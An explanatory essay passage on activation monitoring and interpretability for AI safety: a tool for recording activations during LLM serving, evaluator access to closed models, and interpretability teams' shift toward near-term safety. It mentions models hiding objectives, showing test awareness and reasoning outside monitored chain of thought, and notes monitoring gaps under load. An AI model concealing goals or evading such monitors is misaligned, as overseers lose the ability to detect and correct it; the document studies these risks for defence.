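*Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) explains why activations are hard to record while a deployed model is running. Serving software such as vLLM saves time by recording a fixed sequence of operations for the graphics processor and replaying it with little involvement from the main processor. The usual way to save an activation is to run a short piece of Python code at the chosen layer, which interrupts this replay. Graphics memory is also scarce. The software needs it for the keys and values of current conversations, and keeps overwriting activations to reuse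 their space. Attention weights are even harder to get, because the fastest attention programs never store them in full.

Saving activations also means moving a lot of data. The larger *Olmo 3* model computes a little over 5 megabytes of activations for one early token, so a server processing 2,000 such tokens per second would produce more than 10 gigabytes every second. Saving only the residual stream would reduce this to about 1.3 gigabytes per second.

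Yu and colleagues built DMI-Lib, an open-source tool that separates recording from answering:

1. The operator inserts collection points into the model. When a forward pass reaches one, the graphics processor copies the activation into a reserved part of its own memory and continues.
2. The main processor watches for finished copies and collects them in batches while the model keeps running.
3. It labels each activation with its request and tokens, and sends it to a database.

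The copying in step 1 is part of the recorded sequence, so the replay doesn't have to stop. The table shows how much longer processing took with DMI-Lib and with the best alternative that Yu and colleagues measured in each setting:

| What the tool recorded | DMI-Lib | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream at each layer, and logits | 1.0–3.3% | 20.0–42.5% |
| Seven activations per layer | 0.4–6.8% | 34.0–59.8% |
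| All 325 collection points, including attention weights, while reading prompts | 575–726% | 807% |

The first two rows come from processing a fixed set of requests. When requests arrived continuously, as they do in a public service, DMI-Lib added about 6% on average under moderate load. With one of the alternatives, a plug-in for vLLM, users waited 10 to 15 times as long for the first token.

In the last row, the model produces activations faster than the connection between the two processors can carry them. A larger buffer only delays the resulting slowdown. The operator can record fewer activations or skip some requests, which in one test cut the added time from 692% to 56%. One of DMI-Lib's built-in rules skips the newest requests first. If an operator used this rule for safety monitoring, some conversations would go unrecorded whenever the service was busy.

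Recording can also change the model's output slightly. A collection point may prevent the software from merging two operations, which changes how it rounds numbers. In a test on a small Qwen model, most collection points left the output identical to the last bit, but those for queries and keys altered it at 16-bit precision. This matters to an investigator who needs to reproduce a particular answer exactly.

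The developers' own measurements, on models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, show that the overhead is low enough for routine recording at that size. It could be different for the largest commercial models, which run across many more processors.

Someone still has to interpret what the tool records. Probes use little enough compute to run on every conversation, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical for an NLA to describe every token of a single transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. An operator could realistically use an NLA only on parts of the few conversations that the probes flag.

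### Who can look inside a closed model

For a closed model such as Claude, only the developer can use these methods, unless it gives someone else access to the activations.

Outside evaluators get more access than customers. AISI tested Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models. METR has published an independent review of OpenAI's security incident, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* (2026), and has agreed with Anthropic to investigate that company's four incidents. But an evaluator with transcripts, and even a version of the model without safeguards, may still be unable to run a probe.

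METR also spent from 12 August to 29 October 2026 at Anthropic, studying how much AI speeds up the company's research. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of its report reposted by uncutnews.ch, calls the access unprecedented. The access covered internal data on training, computing power and test results, as well as interviews. Such broad access to a company doesn't by itself allow an evaluator to read a model's activations.

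Anthropic could remove non-public information from the report. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. The same problem would arise if evaluators examined activations, because they could confirm a finding such as the one about test awareness but readers might not see the evidence.

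After the incidents, Anthropic also set new conditions for outside testers, including running tests in closed environments without internet access and monitoring them continuously. These conditions make tests safer, but they don't give testers more insight into the model.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for laws that would go further. As Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, his November 2026 proposal includes mandatory outside testing and evaluators who work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. If that access included the interpretability team's tools, outsiders could check claims that only the developer can check now. It is still a proposal, and much would depend on whether evaluators could run experiments on the model or just read internal documents.

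### From full understanding to near-term safety

On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had substantially changed its priorities over the past year. Its main aim had been to understand neural networks completely by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these work together. The team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring models for misalignment that isn't stated in their outputs and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on model cognition and on how models generalise from their training.

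One of Lindsey's reasons is that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to monitor models. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. This makes it more urgent to develop and test monitors that read activations. These readings may also become less useful if developers train a model against them.

Another reason is that the incidents created a need for investigations that trace misbehaviour to its causes and explain those causes to the public. Lindsey also wants interpretability to help predict how training will affect a model's alignment, so developers can prevent some problems instead of investigating them afterwards.

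Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress on them. They advise researchers to choose a task that stands in for the real goal, try the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model, reading its chain of thought or training a probe, and develop something more complicated only when these fail. The auditing game supports this advice, since a text search found the planted fault almost at once when the agent searched the right data.

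Nanda argues in his talk that near-complete understanding of the network contributed nothing useful to the work on Claude Sonnet's test awareness, because the method that worked was subtracting a difference between activations. He is right about this example, but the researchers already knew which property they wanted to suppress and could observe whether they had succeeded.

The case for the older aim rests on problems where nobody knows what to look for. Shallow Review's overview of this research, *Reverse engineering*, describes the goal as predicting how a model will act in new situations and auditing its alignment with high confidence. Amodei has argued that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and determine what dangerous knowledge a model has. At present, developers learn of each jailbreak only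 when someone finds a prompt that works.

These goals require showing that something is absent. A probe can detect test awareness, and an NLA can point to faulty training data, but neither can show that a model has no hidden objective. A full account of the computation could, because it would leave no unexplained part that might contain one.

No method comes close to such an account for a large model. Even the attribution graphs of Lindsey and colleagues gave satisfying insight into only a minority of single prompts. Given the incidents of 2026, it makes sense for both teams to put more effort into methods that already find real faults. But the field still needs a way to show that a model has no serious hidden fault, and some researchers should keep working on one.
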